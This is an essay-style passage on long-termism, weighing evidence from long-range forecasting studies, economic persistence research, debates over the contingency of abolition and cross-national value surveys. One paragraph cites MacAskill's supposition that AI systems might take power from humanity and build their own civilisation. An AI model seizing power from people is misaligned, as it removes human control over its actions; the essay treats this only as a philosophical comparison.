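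Muehlhauser also looked into the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it difficult to learn much from it. Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they would have to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the current trend, so nobody knows whether the successes were hard to achieve. Forecasters also often had little incentive to be accurate, because no one had planned to check the results. Given these gaps, the track record doesn't justify confidence that long-range forecasting works or that it is impossible.

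Better evidence came when some of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts reached their end dates. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against what had happened by 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

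| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| When projected accuracy falls to that of a 50–50 guess | Not within 100 years | Just after 50 years |

Experts on nuclear weapons made clearly better forecasts than educated non-experts, and at 10 and 25 years they also beat a rule based only on the actual frequency of change. Their average error rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts, and errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast. So some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but expertise doesn't help with every kind of question.

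The projections in the last row deserve less weight because they extend a curve fitted to three horizons, and a 50–50 guess is easy to beat when most of the events are rare. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the period was calm, and participants spent about a minute on each country. A single nuclear war would have reversed some of the rankings. Experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and non-experts put it at 18%. For the next 100 years, the two groups said 40% and 42%, so whatever the experts knew about the first 25 years made almost no difference to their forecast for the whole century.

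### From decades to centuries

None of those forecasters had to predict what difference an action would make, which is what a campaigner needs to know. A study by the research group Rethink Priorities comes closer to testing this, using data from eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The researcher used a statistical model to predict each programme's later effects from its earlier results, over horizons of 1 to 20 years, and compared the predictions with the actual effects. Forecast noise grew gradually and roughly linearly with the horizon.

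The analysis then extends this line into the future and applies the same formula for $D$. The post's summary gives 561 years as the point at which only a tenth of the original estimate survives, while its introduction gives 1,600. Even on the lower figure, the fraction that survives falls slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/t$, so a forecast of constant benefits for a million years would still be worth about 600 years of certain benefit. But this extends a line fitted to 20 years of data to 50,000 times that length, and allowing the line to curve produces a very wide range of answers. The model also assumes from the start that the average programme has no effect, and the trials measured outcomes such as income and weight, where everyone already agreed which direction was better.

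A theoretical result explains why a short record can't show whether long-run effects are predictable. *Forecastability* is the amount by which present information improves on a baseline forecast that ignores it. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) notes that in processes where the influence of the past gradually fades, forecastability eventually falls to zero, but it can follow many different paths. The forecastability of two processes could look alike for 25 years and differ completely after 250. In other processes, the influence of the past never disappears. In the gambler's ruin example, knowing that a society started on step 51 instead of step 50 improves the forecast of its final state by the same small amount forever. If the world will eventually settle into a final state, records from before then may make the distant future look less predictable than it is.

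More data on the accuracy of long-range forecasts will come slowly. According to a Rethink Priorities article, it takes ten years to learn from ten-year forecasts, and hundreds of them may fail for the same reason, as many from 2015 presumably did because of the pandemic. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes a tournament that avoided the wait by asking participants to predict one another's views. But this method rewards participants for knowing the views of their peers, who may all be wrong.

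### Parity, and the difference between knowledge and power

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that many sceptics already make the kind of judgement they call hopeless. If AI systems took power from humanity, he argues, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own rather than leave the universe empty. Anyone who calls an AI takeover bad for the long run is therefore judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and has no obvious ground for refusing to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

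This argument works against people who worry about the long-run effects of AI takeover and dismiss everything else, but not against Schwitzgebel, who can give up both judgements. A sceptic might also say that human and AI civilisations differ far more than two human ones do. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures probably vary enormously in value too. That raises the stakes, $v$, but doesn't help anyone work out which of two futures is better, so $q$ is unchanged.

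Besides ranking destinations, a campaigner has to predict which one the campaign makes more likely. If the world settles within a few decades, this is a forecast over decades, for which there is at least some record of skill. If it settles in a thousand years, the campaigner has to foresee how a fish law will affect politics in 3026, and nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead.

Tarsney attributes the difficulty to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of power, which is more hopeful because knowledge can improve. However, Tarsney's models assume that somebody has already identified the better state, so an intervention can pass every threshold in them and still push toward the worse one. The case of Carthage also suggests that some of the missing knowledge isn't about the future, because historians know what followed and still can't say whether the world is better for it.

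A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raises a related objection to MacAskill's three conditions. The critic finds the arguments for path dependence and persistence surprisingly robust, but sees no evidence that anyone can predict whether the effects will be good. For instance, immortality would let today's powerful people keep their influence indefinitely, but people who live forever might also learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. A space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with help from superintelligent AI.

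The complaint is fair about several of MacAskill's mechanisms. He explicitly leaves open whether a future in which defence is permanently easier than attack would be good or bad. But he does argue for an answer in one case, a global dictatorship.

### Effects with a clearer sign

MacAskill expects a global dictatorship to be worse than average for the long run, partly because people who seek that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator would also never have to hear an opposing argument, and the world would lose the chance for people with different moral views to strike bargains that suit them all. The last two reasons don't depend on knowing which values are correct, so they appeal to people who think their own values may be mistaken and want someone to be able to notice the mistake.

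Thorstad allows that for a few actions of another kind, it is fairly clear whether the long-run effects are good or bad. From the 1990s the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects funded by the United States Congress, found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Astronomers have a good record of prediction over very long periods, and the only evaluative question in judging the survey's long-run value is whether it would be good for humanity to continue. Judging the fish law involves many more questions, including what shoppers, farmers and later parliaments will do because of it.

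Even people with a clear goal may not know how to achieve it. Thorstad notes that effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time) put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the AI industry more careful, and may have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems. Longtermists also lobbied for limits on computer chip exports to China, which may have worsened relations between the two strongest powers. Efforts to prevent a dictatorship could backfire similarly, for example by strengthening one government so much against its rivals that it threatens to impose a dictatorship itself.

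If nobody can find a comparable argument about the fish law's distant effects, the case for the law is not longtermist and rests on how it affects fish alive while it is in force. Those effects may still be reason enough to pass it.

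## Statistical studies of how long cultural effects last

How fast changes in values fade is partly a historical question. Since about 2000, economists have built a large literature on it, known as persistence studies. *LATE for History* (Bisin and Moro 2021) describes two types of study. One documents that a historical phenomenon has persisted, and the other uses that persistence to identify the causes of something in the present.

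Suppose half the provinces of a country began protecting farmed fish in 1826 and the other half didn't. Two centuries later, a researcher asks people in every province how much the welfare of fish matters to them, and fits the equation

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the average answer in province $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the province had the old law and 0 if it didn't, $z_i$ stands for other characteristics such as wealth, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The number of interest is $\beta$, the gap between the two groups that remains after allowing for $z_i$.

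Provinces that passed a law protecting fish may have cared more about fish to begin with, so a later difference in attitudes between them and other provinces does not by itself show that the law had an effect. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance determined which places had the law. They also study people who have moved, because movers keep the influence of their upbringing after leaving their old surroundings. *Persistence: A Critical Review* (2023), on the website of MacAskill's book, separates three questions: whether historical differences persist across generations, whether the data can identify cause and effect, and whether culture carries the effect.

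The method misses reforms that spread. If the law of 1826 had spread to the remaining provinces by 1900, $\beta$ would be zero today, even though the law had changed the whole country. A comparison of countries would have the same problem with the abolition of slavery.

### Effects that seem to last for centuries

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) tests whether the slave trade made Africans less trusting. By the later stages of the trade, people were kidnapping and selling members of their own communities. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had entered slavery, and almost 20% said relatives or friends had sold them.

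Nunn and Wantchekon combined estimates of the number of slaves taken from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey in 17 countries. About 20,000 people from 185 groups rated their trust in neighbours, relatives and others from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). For each standard deviation increase in their measure of slave exports, trust was lower by 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on whom the question was about. The difference between groups is clear, but it explains only about 1% of the variation in individuals' trust in their neighbours.

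To test whether slavers took more people from groups that were already mistrustful, the study uses distance from the coast, which affected how many people a group lost to slavers but had little other obvious connection with trust. The results are similar. In Asia and Europe, distance from the coast has no significant relationship with trust. The researchers also compare the losses of a person's ethnic group with those of the place where the person now lives. Both matter, but the ethnic group's losses matter at least twice as much, which suggests that families pass on norms and that bad local institutions are only part of the explanation.

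The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and had been over for about a century when the survey was done in 2005. Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge that its effects may still be fading, and a single survey can't rule this out. An effect of 0.16 in 2005 could have been 0.16 all along, or it could have been 0.64 a century earlier and halved every 50 years.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) studied a longer period. They found that fewer women work outside the home today in societies that traditionally used the plough. The proposed explanation, which Voth (2020) describes in his survey *Persistence*, is that ploughing takes upper-body strength, so it gave men more bargaining power in the household, and the resulting norms outlasted the farms. The pattern also appears when the researchers use only the differences in plough use that they can predict from which crops suit the soil.

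Voth would find the link between past plough use and modern gender roles more convincing with evidence from the period in between. If countries that used the plough had no unusual gender roles in 1900, and the correlation appeared only after 1950, a persistent norm would be a poor explanation. Any effect the plough had on gender roles was a side effect, since farmers adopted it to grow food.

In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth compare 325 German towns over almost 600 years. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and most of these towns murdered or expelled their Jewish residents. Voigtländer and Voth examine whether those towns were more antisemitic than the others in the 1920s and 1930s.

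Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in German towns that had a medieval pogrom as in towns that did not, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. In 1938, attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94% of the towns with pogroms and 79% of the others, according to the *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, a later defence of the study. On an index that combines six measures of antisemitism, the towns with pogroms scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen town with a pogrom would score above a randomly chosen town without one about 58% of the time.

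Hardly any Jews lived in Germany for much of the intervening period, so the hostility survived largely without contact with Jews. Local customs may have helped sustain it. For example, the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jewish community every year until 1968.

Voigtländer and Voth use the pogroms as a *measure* of medieval antisemitism. The towns with plague pogroms had already seen about 1.5 times as many attacks before the plague as other towns. The evidence therefore shows that a local attitude persisted, but not that the pogroms themselves made anyone more antisemitic in 1928. A campaigner needs evidence that an event can change attitudes long afterwards. An old attitude that survives every attempt to change it would even be a reason to doubt that campaigns work.

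The study also found that the attitude did not persist everywhere. Medieval pogroms essentially do not predict later antisemitism in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a trading network in northern Germany. The link is also weaker in southern cities that were open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750, mainly through immigration. Most of the towns were small, and Voigtländer and Voth estimate that over half of their residents in 1920 had ancestors living in the same place in 1350.

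So an attitude, even a terrible one, may last for six centuries without being locked in. Nobody had fixed antisemitism in place, and an influx of newcomers was apparently enough to break the local tradition.

### Effects that faded

Thorstad argues from this literature that large lasting effects are rare, and cites two studies of American bombing, one by Davis and Weinstein on Japan and one by Miguel and Roland on Vietnam. Decades after the wars, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed on standard economic measures. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

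The recoveries in the bombing studies are cases of mean reversion. The bombs killed people and destroyed buildings, but the locations kept advantages such as a good harbour, so people came back. It is less clear what would return a norm to its old level after a shock, so these studies are weak evidence about values.

Even towns don't always return to the best sites. Voth describes Michaels and Rauch's comparison of Britain and France after the fall of Rome. Town life in Britain collapsed, and the towns that grew up later were more often in places with good access to rivers or the sea. French towns survived, and many stayed in places that had suited the Romans.

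German reunification provides better evidence about beliefs. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans after 45 years of division and found that East Germans were more favourable to redistribution and government intervention. The gap was closing, and Nunn and Wantchekon report an estimate that it would disappear in 20 to 40 years. This is one of the few results in the field that includes an estimate of how fast an effect fades. These figures suggest a half-life of roughly 15 years, which would leave only about 1% of the effect after a century.

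However, the comparison assumes that the two halves of Germany had similar attitudes before 1945. Voth points to evidence that people in the future East Germany already went to church less and voted Communist more, and that more women there had jobs. Some of the later gap may therefore predate the regime. If so, Communist rule changed attitudes less than the raw difference suggests, and the older regional difference was more durable than the regime's effect.

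Research on families suggests that parents alone could not keep an attitude going for centuries. Voth reports that Dohmen and colleagues found that parents' willingness to take risks and trust others explains 7% to 11% of the variation in their adult children's, a correlation of about 0.3. If parents were the only route, and a third of an attitude survived each generation, about 4% would be left after three generations. Survey answers are noisy, so the true correlation is probably higher, but attitudes that last for 600 years presumably also depend on neighbours, churches, schools or festivals.

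### Deliberate attempts to change values

Most of the events in this literature were not attempts to change anyone's values. Slave traders, for example, affected trust as a by-product of seeking money. Attempts by governments and churches to shape beliefs are a closer comparison for someone deciding whether to campaign for fish welfare, but there are far fewer good studies of them.

The Nazi school system was one such attempt. Voigtländer and Voth studied it in a separate paper (2015). Voth summarises the result as an amplification of existing prejudice, in which Nazi schooling strengthened antisemitic beliefs, and policy and local prejudice reinforced each other. The regime got the outcome it wanted, but even a lifelong effect on pupils disappears when they die unless they pass it on to their children. The result also suggests that indoctrination works best where people already partly agree,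 which is discouraging for anyone promoting an unpopular cause.

Valencia Caicedo (2019) studied effects over a longer period, in the lands of the Guaraní people in what are now Paraguay, Brazil and Argentina. Jesuits ran missions there and put unusual effort into schooling their converts, until the Spanish and Portuguese crowns expelled them in the eighteenth century. About 250 years later, education and income are markedly higher in the areas where they worked. Franciscans also ran missions among the Guaraní, but with less emphasis on education, and Voth reports no similar effect around those. The comparison helps to separate the effect of the Jesuits' teaching from the effect of whatever made a place attractive to missionaries in general.

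If this result is right, the Jesuits' influence lasted two and a half centuries after they left, with nobody there to enforce it. It is unclear whether they would have considered this a success, because they built schools to make Christians, and the study measures schooling and income.

Martin Luther's case is similar. Becker and Woessmann (2009) found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were better educated, which they attribute to the Protestant insistence that believers read the Bible. They argue that this education explains why those counties were richer. Luther was presumably not trying to make people richer. In both cases, teaching people to read may have had effects that those who began it did not seek.

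Other attempts have been less successful by their own standards. The Chinese Communist Party tried to stop families from passing down status, but according to Voth, descendants of the pre-revolutionary elite still have more education and higher earnings than the average Chinese person. Lowes and colleagues (2017) tested whether life under the well-organised Kuba kingdom in Central Africa had made people's descendants more inclined to follow rules, and found that they were no more honest than other participants.

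Later generations can also revive an old memory for their own purposes. Ottoman armies pillaged many Austrian towns during their advances on Vienna in 1529 and 1683, and street names and coats of arms still commemorate the attacks. Ochsner and Roesel found that these towns were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. In 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support then rose most in the towns that the Ottomans had attacked. A regression on recent votes alone would appear to be evidence of three centuries of continuous hostility. Voth interprets the pattern as the result of politicians choosing to use a memory that was already available.

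A reformer might hope for the same thing in reverse, with some future movement rediscovering a forgotten fish law and following its example. But the reformer could not control who revived the memory or how they used it.

### Spatial noise

Researchers usually judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). Under ordinary assumptions, chance alone produces a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. Persistence studies routinely report 4 or 5, which made many of their results look too strong to be accidents. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) argues that t-statistics this large can arise simply because neighbouring places resemble each other.

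Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate this with 250 imaginary towns. They independently generate a "historical" value and a "modern" value for each town, giving nearby towns similar numbers. The t-statistic for the relationship between the two values is still beyond 2 in 38% of simulations and beyond 4 in 8%. For estimating an average, these 250 towns contain about as much information as 12 independent ones.

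Broad geographic trends can also produce misleading correlations. If southern Italy differs from northern Italy in many ways, any two of those differences will be correlated across Italian towns. Conley and Kelly re-ran a leading regression from each of 30 well-known studies. When they added only simple controls for location, such as latitude and longitude, about a third of the results were no longer statistically significant.

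Their full method first adds a few smooth surfaces to the regression to absorb patterns that stretch across the map. It then divides the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and calculates the uncertainty as if each block were a single observation. With this method, only two of the 30 results remain significant at the 5% level.

They also run a placebo test, replacing the real historical variable with artificial noise that has a similar spatial pattern. A sound method should find a "significant" effect of this noise about 5% of the time. The median is 27% for the original regressions and 59% for the study of Jesuit missions. Location alone predicts 96% of the variation in that study's mission variable, so the effect of the missions is very hard to distinguish from the effect of anything else that changes gradually across the region.

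Voth had replied to Kelly's first version in 2020. He complained that Kelly tested the simplest regression in each paper and ignored the ones with proper controls. In Becker and Woessmann's simplest regression, for instance, random spatial noise did better than Protestantism 56% of the time, compared with 1% with their full set of controls. Voth also complained that when a paper had several outcomes, Kelly picked one that made it look fragile. He concluded that standard corrections, including one by Conley, were good enough.

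Conley and Kelly's newer paper answers part of this. It uses regressions with the full controls and shows that Conley's own earlier correction still produces too many false positives when neighbouring places are very similar. Under the new method, the Protestantism result has a p-value of 0.12, so a result at least this strong would occur about 12% of the time if there were no effect. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) presents software for the same general problem, including tools for detecting spatial data that behave like random walks, which can make unrelated variables look connected.

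This doesn't show that the past has no effect. With four blocks, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to be significant, so the test will often miss real effects of moderate size. Conley and Kelly say that history's legacy could be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't tell which from the available data. The pogrom study does fairly well, with a p-value of 0.07, whereas the slave trade study's is 0.58. But the slave trade result remains clearly significant under the simpler controls for location, so how convincing it is depends a good deal on how much of the pattern across Africa one attributes to geography.

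*Understanding Persistence*, another paper by Kelly, reports that effect sizes in 25 studies typically fall by over half after basic checks for spatial trends. Clever research designs did no better than simple comparisons. The drop in effect size may matter more than the loss of statistical significance for estimating how much of an effect remains, since it suggests that the published sizes are too large even where the effect is real.

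Guinnane and Hoffman re-ran the pogrom study without Bavaria, which removed more than 70 towns, and some results lost statistical significance. The *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* calls the new results nearly identical. That is fair for synagogue attacks, where the gap between the two groups of towns is still about 15 percentage points, but less so for the 1928 Nazi vote, where the estimated effect falls by half. However, the vote estimates with and without Bavaria are both so imprecise that the drop could be due to chance.

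### Looking for survivors

Researchers choosing from 20 historical events and 10 modern attitudes can test 200 pairs. Even if none of the events had any effect, about ten pairs would look significant at the 5% level. Researchers can usually think of an explanation for each of the ten afterwards.

Voth, who defends the field, takes this problem seriously and suggests that researchers register their hypotheses before looking at the data. He gives the example of witch-hunting. There are good reasons to expect places that persecuted more witches to have more traditional views of women today, and the subject is an obvious one to study, yet he knows of no paper that reports such a link. Perhaps researchers looked, found nothing and never published. If so, the published studies cover only the effects that lasted, and nobody knows how many others faded.

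The events that researchers choose are also enormous. The slave trade lasted four centuries, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe. If shocks on this scale left a difference of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, an ordinary law or campaign would probably leave a smaller one, unless it founds something that keeps working, as the Jesuits' schools may have done. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen write in *Historical Persistence* that the main open question in the field is under what conditions persistence happens. Until somebody answers it, the literature can show that some effects may last for centuries, but not how likely a new one is to last.

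The table gives Conley and Kelly's p-values for the studies they re-tested, first with simple controls for location and then with their full method.

| Event | Time since the event | What remained | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | About 100 years | Trust lower by 0.10–0.16 standard deviations | Below 0.001, then 0.58 |
| Plough | Centuries | Fewer women in paid work | 0.045, then 0.18 |
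| Medieval pogroms | Almost 600 years | Antisemitism higher by 0.3 standard deviations, but no link in Hanseatic cities | 0.01, then 0.07 |
| Jesuit missions | About 250 years | More education and income | 0.19, then 0.51 |
| Nazi schooling | Pupils' lifetimes | Stronger antisemitism | Not re-tested |
| Communist rule in East Germany | 20–40 years | Nothing, by the estimated end of convergence | Part of the gap may predate 1945 |
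| Bombing of Japan and Vietnam | Decades | No significant economic difference | Evidence about economies, not values |

None of these durations comes close to MacAskill's standard for a lasting effect, but they matter more if a lock-in comes within a century or two. Over that period, there is a very large difference between an effect that fades at the East German rate and one that persists as the effect in the pogrom towns apparently did. The studies don't show which of these a new reform would resemble.

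The rates also come from a world in which everyone dies and no state rules everywhere. Each generation had to learn its values from an older one that would soon die, and outsiders often intervened, as when two crowns expelled the Jesuits and when West Germany absorbed the East. A society whose members lived indefinitely, or that had no rivals, might keep its values far longer than any town in these studies, but regressions on data from past centuries can't estimate how much longer.

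## Whether moral change depends on chance: abolition, surveys and convergence

Persistence studies can't measure a change that reached nearly everywhere, and the abolition of slavery is the largest such change. Slavery was legal in most large societies for thousands of years and is now illegal in practically every country. How much the abolitionists did for the far future depends on what would have happened without them, which historians can't observe.

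If a world without the abolitionists would have abolished slavery fifty years later, the abolitionists spared millions of people a life of slavery but made no difference to the year 3026. If societies generally converge on the same values, complement persistence is short for most reforms. If moral change is contingent, a world without the abolitionists might still have slavery in 3026, and today's reformers might have as much influence as the abolitionists did.

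### The argument that abolition was contingent

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was not a foregone conclusion. Elsewhere, he says more cautiously that it "at least arguably, was significantly contingent", a remark quoted in the blog post *Reclaiming Moral Capital*. Individuals had criticised slavery for centuries before a lasting campaign began in Britain in the 1780s. The campaign threatened the large profits that British planters and merchants were making from slavery. In 1833, Parliament agreed to pay slaveowners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending.

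MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* asks why the British abolition movement began when it did. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown answers that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the right circumstances. The Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* episode explains that losing the colonies had damaged Britain's moral standing, and opposing the slave trade was one way to restore it. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), Evangelicals also joined because they wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers because they wanted to strengthen their denomination's identity.

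Brown thinks these circumstances were improbable enough that abolitionism might never have taken off in "very nearby worlds", according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with him. In the same summary, the charity calls abolitionism the only successful and lasting antislavery movement in human history.

Brown and MacAskill mean slightly different things by contingency, though. As HistPhil points out, Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, and MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. The difference matters to reformers because determined people can change history if success depended mostly on activists' choices, but can only prepare and hope for a similar opportunity if it depended mostly on Britain losing a war. Both historical claims could be true, since activists may still have had to make use of an unusual moment.

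### The argument that it was coming anyway

The best-known economic explanation of abolition comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was near its peak in value when Parliament banned it in 1807, and many historians now accept this.

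A longer-run version is harder to refute. Slavery may still have been profitable in 1807, but an industrial economy would eventually have needed educated workers who could change jobs, and would have given factory owners a reason to oppose the planters. Yet some ironworks in the American South used enslaved workers, and both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ran industries on forced labour in the twentieth century. These cases show that industrial societies can use slaves for a while, but it is much less clear whether they would have gone on doing so for centuries.

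Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill credits abolition to moral change and gives too little weight to revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to an independent Haiti without slavery, and it did not depend on campaigning in London. A large uprising in Jamaica shortly before the act of 1833 convinced many people in Britain that slavery had become too dangerous to keep.

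Any account of abolition that consists mainly of campaigners and their arguments has a serious gap if it leaves out resistance by slaves. That resistance doesn't show that abolition was inevitable, because slaves had been rebelling since antiquity and slavery had outlasted their revolts. The French case is mixed evidence. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, during the Haitian revolution, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Slavery stayed abolished in Haiti, where former slaves had an army, but lasted until 1848 elsewhere in the French empire.

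Supporters of inevitability can also point to how quickly abolition spread. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, before the British campaign started. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the United States ended slavery in 1865 after a civil war, and Brazil followed in 1888. A common cause seems more likely than coincidence when so many societies make the same change within about a century.

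However, these societies influenced one another. Quakers were active in both Pennsylvania and London, and antislavery writers on both sides of the Atlantic read each other's pamphlets. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership because Britain pressured them to. If Britain's decision was an accident, many of the later abolitions may have resulted from the same accident.

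### Why one history can't settle it

Suppose slavery had a 95% chance of ending by now if abolition was more or less inevitable, and a 40% chance if it was contingent. Somebody who began undecided and then learned that slavery had ended should put the probability of inevitability at

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.40} \approx 70\%$$

If twenty countries had abolished slavery independently, the odds would be more than 30 million to one. But if nineteen of them copied or obeyed the twentieth, they all count as one observation, and the probability stays near 70%.

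The most useful evidence would therefore be abolition in societies that had no contact with the Atlantic movement, but there is very little of it. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9 and repealed the ban three years later. This suggests that the idea of abolition can arise independently, but not that it tends to prevail.

If wealth and commerce were enough to end slavery, the Netherlands should have been among the first countries to abolish it, but it had only a weak popular movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. This counts against a simple economic explanation, but it doesn't show whether the Dutch would have abolished slavery by 1900 or 2000 without the British example.

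A narrow defeat may show only that chance affected when a reform passed, not whether it would pass. In 1796 a bill to abolish the British slave trade failed in the House of Commons by 74 votes to 70. Five more supporters in the chamber would have given it a majority, so the date of abolition depended on chance. But the Commons voted for abolition by 283 to 16 in 1807, so the earlier defeat delayed it by eleven years.

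Much of the disagreement is about timescale. Suppose Brown is right that the movement needed an improbable moment, and that such a moment has a 10% chance of occurring in any given century. Slavery would then have a 65% chance of ending within a thousand years and a 99.997% chance within ten thousand, provided that abolition lasts once it comes. So abolition could be unlikely within a human lifetime but close to inevitable over the periods longtermists care about. The abolitionists would have changed the very long run only if no such moment would have come again, or if something would have fixed the world's values first.

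### Which opinions gain ground

Abolition is only one case. Opinion surveys cover dozens of moral issues in many countries, but only since about 1980. *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises a 2024 study by Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev. They used answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured the spread of the national averages, which would shrink if values were converging.

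The spread of opinion grew on 27 of the 40 questions. The biggest increases were on questions about individual freedom and obedience. The spread rose by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the issues with the most divergence. The main change was a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

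Most of the divergence came early. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, national values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The average change over all 40 questions was fairly small. Still, forty years of growing trade and communication did not make the world's values more similar overall.

Countries' values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement that homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

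A gap like this can widen even if two countries are changing at the same rate. Suppose 50% of people in one country and 10% in another accept some practice, and in both countries the odds of acceptance (the share who accept it divided by the share who don't) multiply by 1.9 each decade. The gap starts at 40 percentage points and reaches 50 after twenty years. It then shrinks to 34 points after forty years and 14 after sixty, because the first country has few people left to persuade. A survey covering only the first twenty years would show divergence, even though the two countries will end up in nearly the same place.

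Movement in opposite directions is much stronger evidence against convergence. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia over the survey period, while it rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The two countries will not converge on this question unless one of these trends reverses.

### Arguments from harm and fairness

A theory from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm may explain why moral opinions in many countries change in the same direction but at different speeds. According to the theory, nearly everybody responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which psychologists call individualising arguments. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, called binding arguments, persuade moral conservatives but have little effect on moral liberals. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if individualising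 arguments support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

In the model, people occasionally hear an argument for a view they don't hold. Liberals are more likely to move towards the advantaged opinion than away from it. Conservatives are equally easy to persuade in both directions, so their views follow whatever they hear most often, and they hear the advantaged opinion more often as liberals adopt it. Let $l_t$ and $c_t$ be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold that opinion at time $t$, let $q$ be the share of liberals in the population, and let $m_t = q l_t + (1-q)c_t$ be the share of everyone who holds it. Then

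$$l_{t+1} - l_t = ds\big[(1-l_t)\,m_t - (1-a)\,l_t\,(1-m_t)\big]$$

$$c_{t+1} - c_t = dsq\,(l_t - c_t)$$

where $d$ is the chance of hearing an argument in one time step, $s$ is the chance that it persuades, and $a$ is the size of the advantage. If liberals and conservatives start with the same views, a country with twice as many liberals at first changes twice as fast. In the long run everyone adopts the advantaged opinion. So the model implies that countries drift apart for a time and eventually converge.

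Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, tested this on 33 moral questions from surveys in 94 societies. To measure argument advantage, they asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of a question. Ratings from the two countries were almost identical. The researchers compared the ratings with how public opinion had changed since the surveys began, mostly in the 1980s or later.

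| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in log odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
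| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

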